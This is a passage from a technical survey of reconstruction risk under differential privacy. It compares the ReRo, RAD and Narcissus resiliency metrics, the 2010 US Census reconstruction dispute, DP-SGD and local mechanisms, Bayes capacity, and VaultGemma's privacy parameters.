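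Cohen and colleagues first considered a simpler fix, which is to ignore any reconstruction that would match a fresh dataset with probability above a threshold τ. If half of all datasets contain the Mona Lisa, τ must be below 1/2 to exclude that guess. But if the dataset is a string of random bits and the attacker tries to guess one bit, every guess matches a fresh dataset with probability exactly 1/2, so the same τ would exclude every attack. Narcissus resiliency needs no such threshold.

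Another hard case is an attacker who has a person's full record and declares everyone a member of the dataset. Treated as a reconstruction, this attack returns the record the attacker already had, so its success probability is 1, which would be the worst possible score under ReRo. RAD is 1 − 1 = 0, because the attacker makes the same claim about people whose records were absent.

Population patterns raise a similar problem. Suppose a study of thousands of patients finds that 60% of heavy smokers have a certain lung condition, compared with 20% of the whole population. An attacker who knows that the target smokes heavily now guesses that they have the condition. Among heavy smokers, this guess is right 60% of the time, while the best fixed guess for the population, "no condition", is right 40% of the time. With the fixed guess as the baseline, the study seems to have leaked something. But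 RAD is close to 0, because replacing one patient's record would barely change the finding. The finding doesn't count as a leak under Narcissus resiliency either, because a fresh dataset from the same population would contain the same pattern.

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues argue that ReRo overstates the risk from such patterns even if the attacker knows nothing specific about the target. That claim is too strong for Balle and colleagues' definition, which gives the attacker the true prior, including any link between smoking and disease, so the output can help only through the target's own record. ReRo does overstate the risk when the attacker knows that the target smokes, or when the researcher calculates κ from a prior that omits the link.

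### How differential privacy limits the advantage

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues prove that

RAD ≤ TV · (1 − c),

where TV is the mechanism's total variation distance and c is the chance that two independent draws from the prior coincide. The proof has two steps.

1. Fix a target z and a replacement z′. The attacker has the same background knowledge a(z) in both cases, so the attack is a fixed way of processing the output. Processing cannot increase total variation, so the attack's chances of success in the two cases differ by at most TV.
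2. Average over the draws. With probability c, z and z′ are the same record, so the two datasets are identical and the difference is zero. With probability 1 − c, it is at most TV.

For (ε, δ)-DP, the earlier ceiling on total variation turns this into

RAD ≤ (1 − c) · (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

With eight equally likely records, c is 1/8, and at ε = 1 the advantage is at most 0.40. For continuous data, c is 0.

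The bound holds even if the attacker already knows the target's entire record. It therefore has to allow for membership inference, which makes it very loose for attackers who know less. With a million equally likely records and ε = 10, it permits an advantage of 0.9999. But the ReRo bound already showed that an attacker without specific knowledge of the target can recover the record at most 2.2% of the time.

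For this less informed attacker, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues prove that RAD is at most κ(e^ε − 1) + δ, which is the ReRo bound, κe^ε + δ, minus κ. The two measures therefore give nearly the same information about such attackers and differ mainly in whether the score includes lucky guesses.

This difference matters when a designer sets a limit on risk. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues found that a query with ten possible records needs less Laplace noise if the designer limits RAD rather than ReRo to the same number. Part of this reduction comes from the metrics' different scales. With ten equally likely records, an attacker who ignores the output is right 10% of the time, so ReRo cannot fall below 0.1 however much noise is added, whereas RAD can reach 0.

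Subtracting the baseline also discards information. A RAD of 0.1 can mean that the attacker's success rose from 85% to 95%, or from almost 0% to 10%. A patient with a rare disease may find the second change much more alarming. Reporting both success rates would avoid this ambiguity.

### Attackers who know something about the target

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues tested an attack that did not use a mechanism's output, to show how well an attack can do without any leak. They trained a classifier on 49,000 public records and used it to predict a sensitive attribute of other people from their remaining attributes. The sensitive attribute was race, with eight categories, in a census dataset of 1,676,013 records, and ethnicity, with two categories, in a dataset of 925,128 Texas hospital patients.

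| Dataset | Success probability, as in ReRo | RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.81 | 0 |
| Texas hospitals | 0.73 | 0 |

The zeros were guaranteed, because an attack that ignores the output does equally well whichever record the mechanism used. The other scores show how accurate ordinary prediction can be. A ReRo score has to be compared with κ, which here is the frequency of the most common race or ethnicity, so these scores alone are not evidence against ReRo. If 80% of the people in the census sample shared one race, a score of 0.81 would be unremarkable.

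In a second experiment, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues tested the published ReRo bounds by training models on MNIST with DP-SGD. The training data contained 999 known images and one target drawn from eight equally likely candidates. Each of the 100 training steps used every example, and the attacker saw all the noisy gradients. They compared three attackers: one who knew nothing specific about the target, one who knew which digit it showed, and one who had the target image and wanted to know whether it was in the training data.

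The first attacker stayed within the bound 1 − f(κ), but the other two exceeded it. Membership inference succeeded with probability above 0.6 even when ε was 4 or less. The RAD bounds held for all three attackers, and the measured advantage came close to the general bound in the two cases where the attacker had specific knowledge. Experiments with pictures of clothing gave similar results.

DP-SGD's guarantee held, but an assumption in the last step of the proof of 1 − f(κ) failed. That step assumes that any guess based on an output produced without the target's record has at most a κ chance of being right. This is true if the guess depends only on the output. An attacker who also knows the target's digit can choose a guess that fits that digit, so the guess is no longer independent of the target.

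Suppose the eight candidates are two pictures each of four different digits, and the training run has μ = 1. For κ = 1/8, the published bound is 44%. An attacker who knows the digit can pick one of its two pictures at random and be right 50% of the time without using any gradients.

The bound can be repaired by calculating κ for someone who already has the attacker's knowledge. In this example, κ becomes 1/2 and the bound rises to 84%. For an attacker who has the whole image, κ and the bound are both 1. ReRo then remains correct but, unlike RAD, gives no information about membership.

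A generous definition of success can also make a guess look like a leak. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues attacked a noisy sum of people's weekly working hours, which ranged from 0 to 100. When they allowed an error of 100 hours, every guess counted as correct and the success probability was 1, although the release gave the adversary no advantage. RAD rose as they relaxed the threshold to 40 hours, then fell as they relaxed it further and guessing became easier.

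Narcissus resiliency also depends on what the attacker knows. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mechanism that takes each person's string of random bits, divides it into pairs, and publishes whether the two bits in each pair are equal. An attacker who sees only this output can't guess noticeably more than half the bits in anyone's string. But one who also has a long list of candidate strings, including the real ones, can identify nearly everyone in the dataset by searching for candidates that match the output.

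It is debatable whether this second attacker extracted the strings from the release or already had them. If the records are random draws from the list, the mechanism fails Narcissus resiliency, because the definition covers attackers who know the distribution, and so have the list, and a fresh dataset would mostly lack the strings they recover. Kaplan and colleagues propose a version in which the distribution is random and unknown to the attacker, and S is compared with a fresh dataset from that same distribution. An attacker without the list can't carry out the search, so the same mechanism may pass. They don't offer this version as a privacy definition, since an attacker may still learn sensitive facts without reconstructing a record.

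### The dispute over the 2010 Census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census. Many describe a single census block, the smallest area the Bureau reports on, and some blocks have only one resident. In the reconstruction attack that led the Bureau to adopt differential privacy, its researchers used these statistics to rebuild a record of each resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. According to *Equitable differential privacy*, 46.48% of the records matched a real person exactly, and 70.98% matched if age could be off by a year.

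The Bureau then linked the rebuilt records to commercial lists of names and addresses, and reported correctly re-identifying about 17% of the population. The figure was 58%, or roughly 180 million people, in a worst case where the attacker's names and addresses were as accurate as the census's own. *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) quotes the Bureau's chief scientist, John Abowd, calling the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming."

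Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not compared its match rate with random guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes, drawing each resident's age and sex from the national distribution. A newly drawn combination of age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity on each block is right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's match rate of 46.48%.

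Ruggles and Van Riper found further support in a Bureau test of swapping, an older protection that exchanges households between areas before tabulation. When the Bureau swapped half of all households, the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. The Bureau concluded that swapping gives little protection, while Ruggles and Van Riper concluded that most matches had never depended on the real residents' records. Their explanation is convincing for the average match rate, because the test resembles the second term of RAD, where the attack runs after another record has replaced the target's, and swapping barely changed the attack's success.

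On blocks with fewer than ten people, however, the Bureau matched just over 20% of records, while the random simulation matched only 2.6%, even though the simulation had to get only age and sex right. Ruggles and Van Riper attribute the Bureau's low rate to the main table's five-year age groups, which give an attacker about a one in five chance of picking the exact year. If that explains most of the errors, the attack got nearly everything else right on these blocks. They themselves say that anyone can rearrange this table into individual records with near-perfect accuracy, apart from exact age.

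Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published data and lead to different identifications. Ruggles argued that a private investigator would give up after realising that most of the reconstructed data were wrong.

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) answers both objections by calculating how much two reconstructions could differ while fitting the same tables. For 70% of populated blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of records could differ. An attacker can repeat this calculation with public data to learn which blocks have been reconstructed exactly.

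These figures use 38 age groups instead of exact ages, an easier standard than the one behind the 46.48% match rate. The reconstruction also recovers the Bureau's file after swapping, which can differ from people's original answers. To measure what an attacker would learn about real people, Abowd and colleagues linked the reconstructed records to lists of named people and compared the inferred race and ethnicity with the original census responses. The table shows the percentage of linked people whose inferred race and ethnicity were correct.

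| Source of race and ethnicity | Commercial lists | Lists as accurate as the census |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2 | 77.9 |
| Most common answer on the block | 45.9 | 76.6 |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's answers | 39.9 | 66.3 |
| Original census records | 49.4 | 86.1 |

The critics were right on national averages, because with the commercial lists, guessing the most common answer on the block did better than the reconstruction. Even the original records gave a correct result less than half the time, since the lists were often wrong about where people lived, their sex or their age.

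Abowd and colleagues argue that these averages hide the people most at risk. One Alabama block has 12 Black residents and four white residents. The only man aged 67 to 69 is white, so guessing the block's most common race would be wrong for him. Anyone who knows his age and address can read his race from the reconstruction, and without his record the tables would show no man of that age on the block.

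The attack inferred race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people who lived on exactly reconstructed blocks, had a unique combination of sex and age group, and differed in race or ethnicity from the most common answer. Guessing the most common answer is wrong for all of them by definition. They made up about 1% of the population, so even near-perfect success against them hardly changes a national average.

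The random-guess baseline also includes some of the information whose disclosure is in dispute. Ruggles and Van Riper took each block's most common race from the published census tables, and on a block with one or two residents, that table may itself reveal someone's answer. Abowd and colleagues also use published tables in their own baseline and say that this probably understates the leak.

The two sides also disagree about how much harm an attack could do. Ruggles and Van Riper think census answers are not very sensitive and are often easy to find elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues reply that race was only an illustration, and that similar attacks could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or a household with more people than its lease allows. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, reports no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified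 person's answers. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, point out that an attacker exploiting a breach has little reason to report it, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety.

### Whether population patterns can violate privacy

Both sides accept that some accurate guesses are legitimate. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* describes predicting the majority race on each block as a "simple inference non-attack", because census data should support such predictions. Abowd and colleagues cite Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of 20,463 residents identified only as white. Anyone could infer with 96.7% confidence that a resident called Jane Doe is white, even if she had not answered the census. Differential privacy permits this inference by design, just as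 it permits learning that smoking is linked to cancer.

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor showed in 2010 that a publisher who wanted to rule out all such inferences could publish nothing useful. Suppose someone knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average woman in her country. A survey that publishes the average height of women there then reveals her height to that person, whether or not she took part. For any release that teaches its readers something new, an attacker could have background knowledge that, combined with the new fact, reveals someone's secret.

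Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala reached a related result in 2011. If an attacker believes that either everyone in a town has a disease or nobody does, any useful count of cases reveals whether each resident is ill, just as the noisy average did when every database entry was the same bit. A useful guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how the data arose or a narrower definition of a leak.

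These inferences are arguably still a privacy harm. If an insurer learns from a study that smokers are more likely to fall ill and raises a smoker's premium, the smoker pays more whether or not their record was in the study. A baseline that subtracts what the attacker could learn from other people's records scores this harm as zero.

Jarmin and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They compare measures of absolute risk, measures of how far a release changes an attacker's beliefs, and differential privacy's comparison with what would have happened without the person's record. No measure meets all their requirements, but they conclude that differential privacy's comparison meets the most and absolute risk the fewest. One requirement is that a measure should treat near-perfect inference about a person as a high risk. For example, they count it as a disclosure if a dataset reveals that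 all ten men of a particular age and ethnicity in a zip code have cancer.

A baseline that omits one person's record can miss this disclosure. If one of the ten men withdraws, the other nine all still have cancer, so an attacker can confidently guess that he does too. RAD would give that guess little weight because it changes only one record at a time.

Differential privacy gives more protection here than this comparison suggests. As with Athena's clones, when k records change together, an output can shift an attacker's odds by a factor of at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, the odds between "all ten men have cancer" and "none do" can shift by a factor of at most about 2.7. For a pattern among 10,000 smokers, kε is 1,000, so the limit has no practical effect. A small ε can therefore hide a fact about ten neighbours while still allowing researchers to learn about smoking and disease.

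## Why equal privacy parameters can give unequal reconstruction risk

Developers usually state a mechanism's privacy as two numbers, ε and δ. Two mechanisms with the same ε and δ can give an attacker very different chances of recovering a record, and so can two training runs of the same algorithm.

### Two ways to randomise an answer

In local differential privacy, each person randomises their own record before sharing it. Suppose the record is one of m equally likely values, such as a home district. Generalised randomised response extends the coin-flipping survey to m values. It reports the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + m − 1) and each other value with probability 1/(e^ε + m − 1).

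Optimal unary encoding represents the value as a row of m bits, with a 1 in the true value's position and 0s elsewhere, and randomises each bit separately. The 1 stays a 1 with probability 1/2, and each 0 becomes a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). Changing the true value affects two bits, which together change the probability of any report by a factor of at most e^ε. Both mechanisms therefore satisfy ε-DP.

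Guerra-Balboa and colleagues calculated the highest reconstruction advantage (RAD) that any attack can reach, meaning its success rate minus the rate when the mechanism used another record. For an attacker who wants the whole value and knows nothing specific about the target, it is

(1 − 1/m) · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + m − 1)

for generalised randomised response, and

((e^ε − 1)/(2m)) · (1 − (e^ε/(e^ε + 1))^(m − 1))

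for optimal unary encoding. As ε grows, the first expression approaches 1 − 1/m, the largest advantage possible. The second approaches (m − 1)/(2m), so it never passes one half. Unary encoding erases the true value's 1 in half of all reports, however large ε is.

Setting the first formula equal to 0.1 gives the ε a designer could allow under randomised response. For a secret with 2 possible values, e^ε is 1.5 and ε is about 0.41. For one with 100 values, ε is about 2.50. Using 2.50 for the two-valued secret would raise the advantage from 0.1 to 0.42.

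The table gives the advantage for 100 values. Its last two columns are for an attacker who already suspects a particular value and only wants to check whether the report came from it. This is the local version of membership inference.

| ε | Whole value, randomised response | Whole value, unary encoding | Checking a value, randomised response | Checking a value, unary encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
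| 1 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Unary encoding protects the whole value better in every row. But at ε = 1, it gives an attacker who is checking a suspicion more than ten times the advantage that randomised response gives. Randomised response gives this attacker the larger advantage only when e^ε exceeds m − 3, which happens at ε ≈ 4.6 for m = 100 values. Below that point, neither mechanism is safer against both attackers, even when ε is the same.

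Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also tested the formulas on taxi journeys in Porto, with 3,052 possible locations, and the measured advantages matched the predicted ones. At ε = 10, the formulas predict an advantage of 0.88 for randomised response and 0.47 for unary encoding.

The ceiling of one half is an average over reports that differ widely in risk. At ε = 10 with 100 values, false 1s appear in fewer than 0.5% of reports. Half the people therefore send a row of 0s that reveals almost nothing, while the other half send a row from which an adversary can identify their value almost with certainty.

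### Training runs with the same guarantee

Different combinations of DP-SGD settings can give the same privacy guarantee. Hayes and colleagues varied q, the probability that an example enters a batch, from 0.01 to 0.99. They kept the number of steps at 100 and the clipping threshold at 1, and adjusted the noise so that every run satisfied (4, 10^−5)-DP. The attacker had ten candidate images, so a blind guess was right 10% of the time.

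| Sampling probability q | Upper bound on success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 0.20 | About 0.15 |
| 0.99 | About 0.35 | About 0.32 |

Under the same guarantee, the attack beat the 10% baseline by about 5 percentage points in one run and 22 in the other. The gap widened at larger ε. At ε = 32 with 100 candidates, the upper bound was 0.4 for q = 0.01 and 1 for q = 0.99. Using more steps at a fixed ε generally raised the bound too.

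The clipping threshold C can also affect reconstruction risk, even though ε doesn't depend on it because the noise scales with C. When Hayes and colleagues set C to 0.1, training clipped every gradient and the attack nearly reached its bound. With C = 1, the average gradient was shorter than the threshold, and the attack fell further short of the bound. They conjecture that this reduction in risk is real, since a record with a short gradient gets more noise than necessary. Widening the network's hidden layer a hundredfold made almost no difference.

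Language models show a similar effect. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with DP-SGD under different settings, all calibrated to the same (ε, δ), and found that the models differed significantly in how much they memorised, a spread they call empirical privacy variance. Developers normally fix the privacy budget and then choose the settings that give the most useful model, and this practice often increased memorisation. Hu and colleagues propose rules that take memorisation into account when choosing settings.

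A good result for one private model is therefore weak evidence about other models with the same parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a test in which the developers prompted a language model trained with differential privacy with 50 tokens (words or word fragments) from each of about a million training passages, then checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had reproduced some text. But they tested only one private model, so the result can't show whether a model trained with other settings and the same ε would also have reproduced nothing.

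### Gaussian noise against random rotation

Biswas and colleagues compared two kinds of noise in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send their gradients to a central server. One was the Gaussian noise of DP-SGD. The other was von Mises–Fisher noise, which satisfies metric privacy. This mechanism scales the gradient to length 1 and then rotates it randomly, favouring directions close to the original. The researchers matched the two mechanisms by ε after the conversion through Rényi DP, with δ = 1/60,000.

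The model was a small network with 13,700 parameters, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. Without noise, it was 94.0% accurate on digits and 84.7% on clothing. At ε = 0.49, Gaussian noise lowered these to 86.6% and 74.9%, while rotation lowered them to 33.0% and 45.0%. The gap between the two methods narrowed at larger ε, but Gaussian noise gave better accuracy throughout the range tested, up to ε = 173.

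For the reconstruction attack, the server received a noisy gradient computed from 128 images. It started from invented images and adjusted them until their gradient pointed in the same direction as the noisy one. The table reports structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, and mean squared error (MSE).

| Protection | ε | Similarity, digits | MSE, digits | Similarity, clothing | MSE, clothing |
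|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.235 | 1.37 | 0.230 | 0.41 |
| Clipping only | – | 0.258 | 2.64 | 0.156 | 1.73 |
| Gaussian | 0.49 | 0.105 | 3.92 | 0.047 | 2.50 |
| Rotation | 0.49 | −0.004 | 4.40 | 0.002 | 2.95 |
| Gaussian | 173 | 0.244 | 2.82 | 0.138 | 1.83 |
| Rotation | 173 | 0.014 | 4.31 | 0.009 | 2.88 |

Rotation at ε = 173 resisted the attack better than Gaussian noise at ε = 0.49, on both datasets and by both measures. The two measures don't always agree, though. Clipping the digits' gradients nearly doubled the squared error but slightly increased the similarity.

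Much of the difference comes from how ε is calculated for each mechanism. The calculation for rotation assumes that changing one record could reverse the direction of the batch's average gradient, which can happen only if the other gradients nearly cancel out. For the Gaussian mechanism, clipping ensures that adding or removing one record moves the average by at most 1/128 of the clipping length, so the noise only has to mask a change of that size. Rotation therefore adds much more noise at the same ε. At ε = 0.49, a rotated gradient keeps on average only about 0.5% of its length in the original direction.

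Extra noise may not be the whole explanation, since Biswas and colleagues report that rotation still protected better when they matched the mechanisms for accuracy. But their matching by ε is rough, because their calculation for rotation counts three releases, one for each pass through the data, while a pass with batches of 128 contains about 470 noisy updates. Counting every update would raise rotation's ε. The attack was also designed for gradients without noise, so one that models the noise might do better against either mechanism.

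### Bayes capacity

Because ε predicted the attack's error so poorly, Biswas and colleagues proposed Bayes capacity as a measure of reconstruction risk. For a mechanism M with input x and output y, it is

C(M) = Σ_y max_x Pr[M(x) = y],

with an integral of the highest density in place of the sum when outputs are continuous. If the N possible secrets are equally likely and the attacker has one guess, the best strategy is to name the secret that gives the observed output the highest probability. This succeeds with probability C(M)/N. The capacity is therefore the factor by which the output multiplies the attacker's chance of success. It is 1 for a mechanism that leaks nothing and N for one that reveals everything. At ε = 5 with 100 values, it is 60 for generalised randomised response and 37 for unary encoding.

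A theorem on information leakage extends this to secrets that are not equally likely. For any prior and any non-negative measure of gain, seeing the output multiplies the attacker's expected gain by at most the capacity C(M). The chance of a successful reconstruction is therefore at most κ · C(M), where κ is the baseline. For an ε-DP mechanism whose other inputs are fixed, C(M) is at most e^ε, so this limit is at least as tight as κe^ε.

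Biswas and colleagues plotted the capacities of both mechanisms against the attack's squared error. The two mechanisms gave similar errors when their capacities were similar, but different errors when their values of ε were equal. As ε rose, the error fell under Gaussian noise but stayed almost flat under rotation. This is good evidence against using ε to compare these two mechanisms. The evidence for using capacity instead is weaker, since it comes from one attack, two kinds of noise and two sets of tiny images.

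Capacity also leaves a good deal out.

- It averages over outputs, so a rare output can still expose someone completely.
- It says little about membership. The mechanism that always publishes the first bit of a 1,000-bit record has a capacity of only 2, yet it separates some pairs of records with certainty.
- It covers the best attack for the worst prior. Against a particular attack, the mechanism with the higher capacity may be the safer one.
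- Biswas and colleagues calculated it for the noise in a single update, assuming that any gradient could occur. Real images produce only some of these gradients, so the true capacity may be lower.

Capacity values can also be too large to serve as a guarantee. For rotation at ε = 0.49, the formula gives a capacity of about 10^32, but an attacker with a shortlist of ten images needs only a tenfold increase in the chance of guessing correctly to identify the right one. In these experiments, capacity could rank the two mechanisms but not certify that either was safe. Biswas and colleagues recommend using capacity alongside ε, because neither measure is reliable against all attacks on its own.

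### One point on a curve

A mechanism satisfies many pairs of ε and δ at once, and its trade-off function f determines all of them. A single published pair fixes one point on the curve and leaves the rest unspecified.

Suppose an attacker has ten equally likely candidates and faces one of three mechanisms that all satisfy (4, 10^−5)-DP. Against generalised randomised response, the attacker picks the right candidate 86% of the time. Against the two training runs of Hayes and colleagues, the attacker's success rate is at most about 35% with q = 0.99 and 20% with q = 0.01. Neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record for randomised response, and by the addition or removal of one record for the training runs. If the training runs also used replacement, they would need more noise to satisfy the same parameters, which would widen the gap.

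The mechanisms differ in how often they produce strong evidence. Under randomised response, 86% of reports favour the true value over any other by a factor of e^4, about 55. When every example takes part in every training step, the evidence exceeds that factor in only about 6 runs out of 100,000. Events that rare determine ε when δ is 10^−5, but they hardly change the success rate of an attacker who starts with a 10% chance.

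Random batches concentrate the leak further. With a sampling rate of q = 0.01 and 100 steps, the target is in none of the batches in 37% of runs, so the attacker can only guess. In a few runs, the target is in several batches and much more information about it leaks. The developer has to choose the noise to control those few runs, while the attacker's overall success depends mostly on the other runs.

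### The worst pair and the full list of candidates

Differential privacy compares records two at a time, and its parameter depends only on the pair that is easiest to tell apart. A reconstruction attack has to pick one record from a whole list, so its success depends on how easily each pair in the list can be told apart.

Suppose a mechanism publishes a number between 0 and 1 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the secret is one of m evenly spaced candidates. The gap between neighbouring candidates is 1/(m − 1), and the best attack guesses the candidate nearest to the output. For a candidate inside the range, the guess is right if the noise is smaller than half a gap in either direction, which has probability 2Φ(1/(2σ(m − 1))) − 1. For a candidate at either end, noise in one of the two directions does no harm, so the probability is Φ(1/(2σ(m − 1))). Averaging over the candidates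 and subtracting the baseline of 1/m gives the formula of Guerra-Balboa and colleagues,

RAD = (1 − 1/m) · (2Φ(1/(2σ(m − 1))) − 1).

With σ = 0.25, the mechanism satisfies DP with ε of about 24 at δ = 10^−5. An attacker choosing between 0 and 1 is right 97.7% of the time. Adding candidates between 0 and 1 leaves ε unchanged, because 0 and 1 are still the easiest pair to tell apart, but it makes each candidate harder to distinguish from its neighbours.

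In the last column of the table, the mechanism instead publishes a point in many dimensions, with the same noise in every coordinate, and any two candidates are at distance 1 from each other. The worst pair is as easy to separate as before, so ε is the same.

| Candidates | Chance by guessing | Success, evenly spaced on a line | Success, all equally far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
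| 11 | 9.1% | 23.5% | 87% |
| 101 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 62% |

Adding noise to a single number makes nearby values hard to tell apart, but in a gradient with thousands of coordinates, every candidate can be far enough from the others to remain distinguishable. A designer who finds a noisy average hard to invert has therefore learned little about how hard it is to invert a noisy gradient with the same ε.

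The same contrast appears under pure DP, which has no δ. With 11 candidates and ε = 5, Laplace noise on a number between 0 and 1 allows an advantage of 0.20, while generalised randomised response allows 0.85.

Even when all pairs of values are equally easy to separate, an attacker with one guess cannot succeed with probability above the earlier limit β, which is e^ε/(e^ε + m − 1) for m equally likely values. Generalised randomised response reaches this limit, so it is the worst case for exact reconstruction of equally likely values under pure DP.

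### Reporting the whole curve

Kulynych and colleagues would reply that much of this disagreement comes from reducing a mechanism to its privacy parameters too early, and that their bound, 1 − f(κ), uses the whole trade-off function.

Their reply works well for the training runs, where the curves of the individual runs give bounds of 0.20 and 0.35, fairly close to the attack's success of 0.15 and 0.32. It also helps with the local mechanisms. At ε = 5 with 100 values, the curves limit success to 61% for randomised response and 50% for unary encoding, and the best attacks reach 60% and 37%. Publishing the curve gives users much more information than publishing only ε and δ.

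But the curve still describes the worst pair of records. The two arrangements of candidates in the last table have the same curve, so they get the same bounds on the attacker's success rate, 99.6% for 11 candidates and 95% for 101. These bounds are close to the actual rate when the candidates are all far apart. When 101 candidates lie on a line, the attacker succeeds only 2.6% of the time, so the bound is 37 times the actual rate. Similarly, the curve for rotated gradients would describe two opposite gradients that one person's record would almost never produce.

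It is less clear how much of the variation between language models would disappear if they all had the same curve. Hu and colleagues held only ε and δ fixed, so some of their models may have had different curves. The standard curve for DP-SGD also covers all the noisy gradients, while memorisation depends on what the finished model can still reproduce. Hu and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the variation and point out limits in existing privacy auditing methods, but leave the cause open.

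Guerra-Balboa and colleagues provide an exact alternative for designers who know the mechanism's output probabilities. For each output, the best attack picks the candidate with the largest product of its prior probability and the amount by which it makes the output more likely than average. Adding these largest products over all outputs gives the highest RAD any attack can reach, for exact reconstruction by an attacker with no specific knowledge of the target. The calculation distinguishes candidates on a line from candidates that are far apart, but it requires a prior. The trade-off function needs no prior, so it remains valid if the designer has misjudged what the attacker believes.

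## Differentially private releases from which records can still be recovered

Cohen and colleagues treat an algorithm as safe if it satisfies differential privacy with small enough parameters. But the definition of differential privacy sets no upper limit on ε or δ, and the designer decides what counts as one record, so a release can satisfy the definition and still let an attacker recover someone's data.

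### One random record

The mechanism that publishes one of n records at random satisfies (0, 1/n)-DP. Suppose n is a million and each record is too long to guess. An attacker always recovers someone's record, but recovers a particular person's with probability one in a million, and reconstruction advantage (RAD) is also about one in a million.

RAD and reconstruction robustness (ReRo) both measure reconstruction of a single target, so this mechanism appears nearly harmless under either metric. But Narcissus resiliency counts a match with any record in the dataset. The published record always matches the real dataset and almost never matches a fresh dataset, so the mechanism fails that test unless δ is close to 1.

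This result doesn't contradict any theorem. With ε = 0, differential privacy limits each person's added risk to δ, and over n people these risks add up to nδ, which is 1. It is therefore a mistake to read δ as the chance that anyone is exposed. A person deciding whether to contribute data may reasonably accept a one-in-a-million risk, but a curator who has to answer for every breach can't accept a release that is certain to expose someone.

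Google trained the language model *VaultGemma* with δ = 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data contained about 13 trillion tokens, or roughly n = 13 billion sequences, so δ is slightly above 1/n. A mechanism that publishes one training sequence outright could therefore satisfy the published ε and δ. DP-SGD doesn't fail in this way, because its Gaussian noise always leaves some doubt, and the same training run also satisfies the definition with a smaller δ and a larger ε.

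### A secret with two possible values

With ε = ln 9, about 2.2, randomised response reports the true bit 90% of the time. If 1,000 people take part and their true answers are evenly split, an attacker who takes every report as true gets about 900 bits right, compared with about 500 by guessing.

The guarantee predicts this result exactly, since an ε of 2.2 allows the odds on each bit to rise from even to 9 to 1. Calling 2.2 a small ε without considering how many values the secret can take overstates the protection it guarantees.

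The same calculation applies to membership. In *Bounding Membership Inference*, Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) study an attack's precision, which is the fraction of the people it labels as members who really are members. If each person had an even chance of being in the dataset, ε-DP limits precision to 1/(1 + e^(−ε)), or 90% at ε = ln 9. Thudi and colleagues propose lowering this prior chance instead of ε. If an organisation draws its training records at random from a pool ten times as large, the limit at the same ε falls to 50%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this sampling hampered a leading attack much more than a stronger DP guarantee did. Sampling would not help the survey respondents, because the attacker already knows that they took part.

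A large ε doesn't always lead to recovery, either. In *SoK*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) attacked synthetic tables, whose artificial records imitate the statistics of real ones. The attacker knew a few facts about each person, such as age and sex, and used the synthetic table to predict the rest. The researchers raised ε from 0.1 to 1,000 for six differentially private generators. The attacks' score improved until ε reached about 10, then rose by at most 3.5 percentage points over the rest of the range.

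At that point the generators limited reconstruction more than the noise did. They could represent only part of the structure in the data, so reducing the noise exposed little more. Most of the correct guesses also came from population patterns, which differential privacy doesn't hide. At ε = 1,000, the protection for people in the data came from the generator's limitations, and a more expressive generator with the same guarantee might memorise their records.

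### Many records about one person

A guarantee for one record weakens for someone who has several. Suppose two datasets differ in two records. Changing one record at a time and applying the definition twice gives

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

For k records, the same argument gives parameters of kε and δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). This property is called group privacy.

*VaultGemma* has a privacy guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence, which counts repeated sequences as separate units. Its developers sampled some documents into the training data up to seven times, though they sampled most fewer than three times. The table shows what the guarantee implies for a random nine-digit number that appears in k sequences. The last column is the ReRo bound, κe^ε + δ, with ε and δ for the group of k sequences.

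| Sequences containing the number | ε | δ | Highest chance of guessing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10^−10 | 7.5 in a billion |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10^−10 | 56 in a billion |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 | 0.12% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | 49% |
| 11 | 22 | 0.06 | No limit |

The developers also pack text into fixed-length sequences, which can split a document in two. Seven copies of a split document would occupy 14 sequences. For a person whose emails fill 50 sequences, ε is 100.

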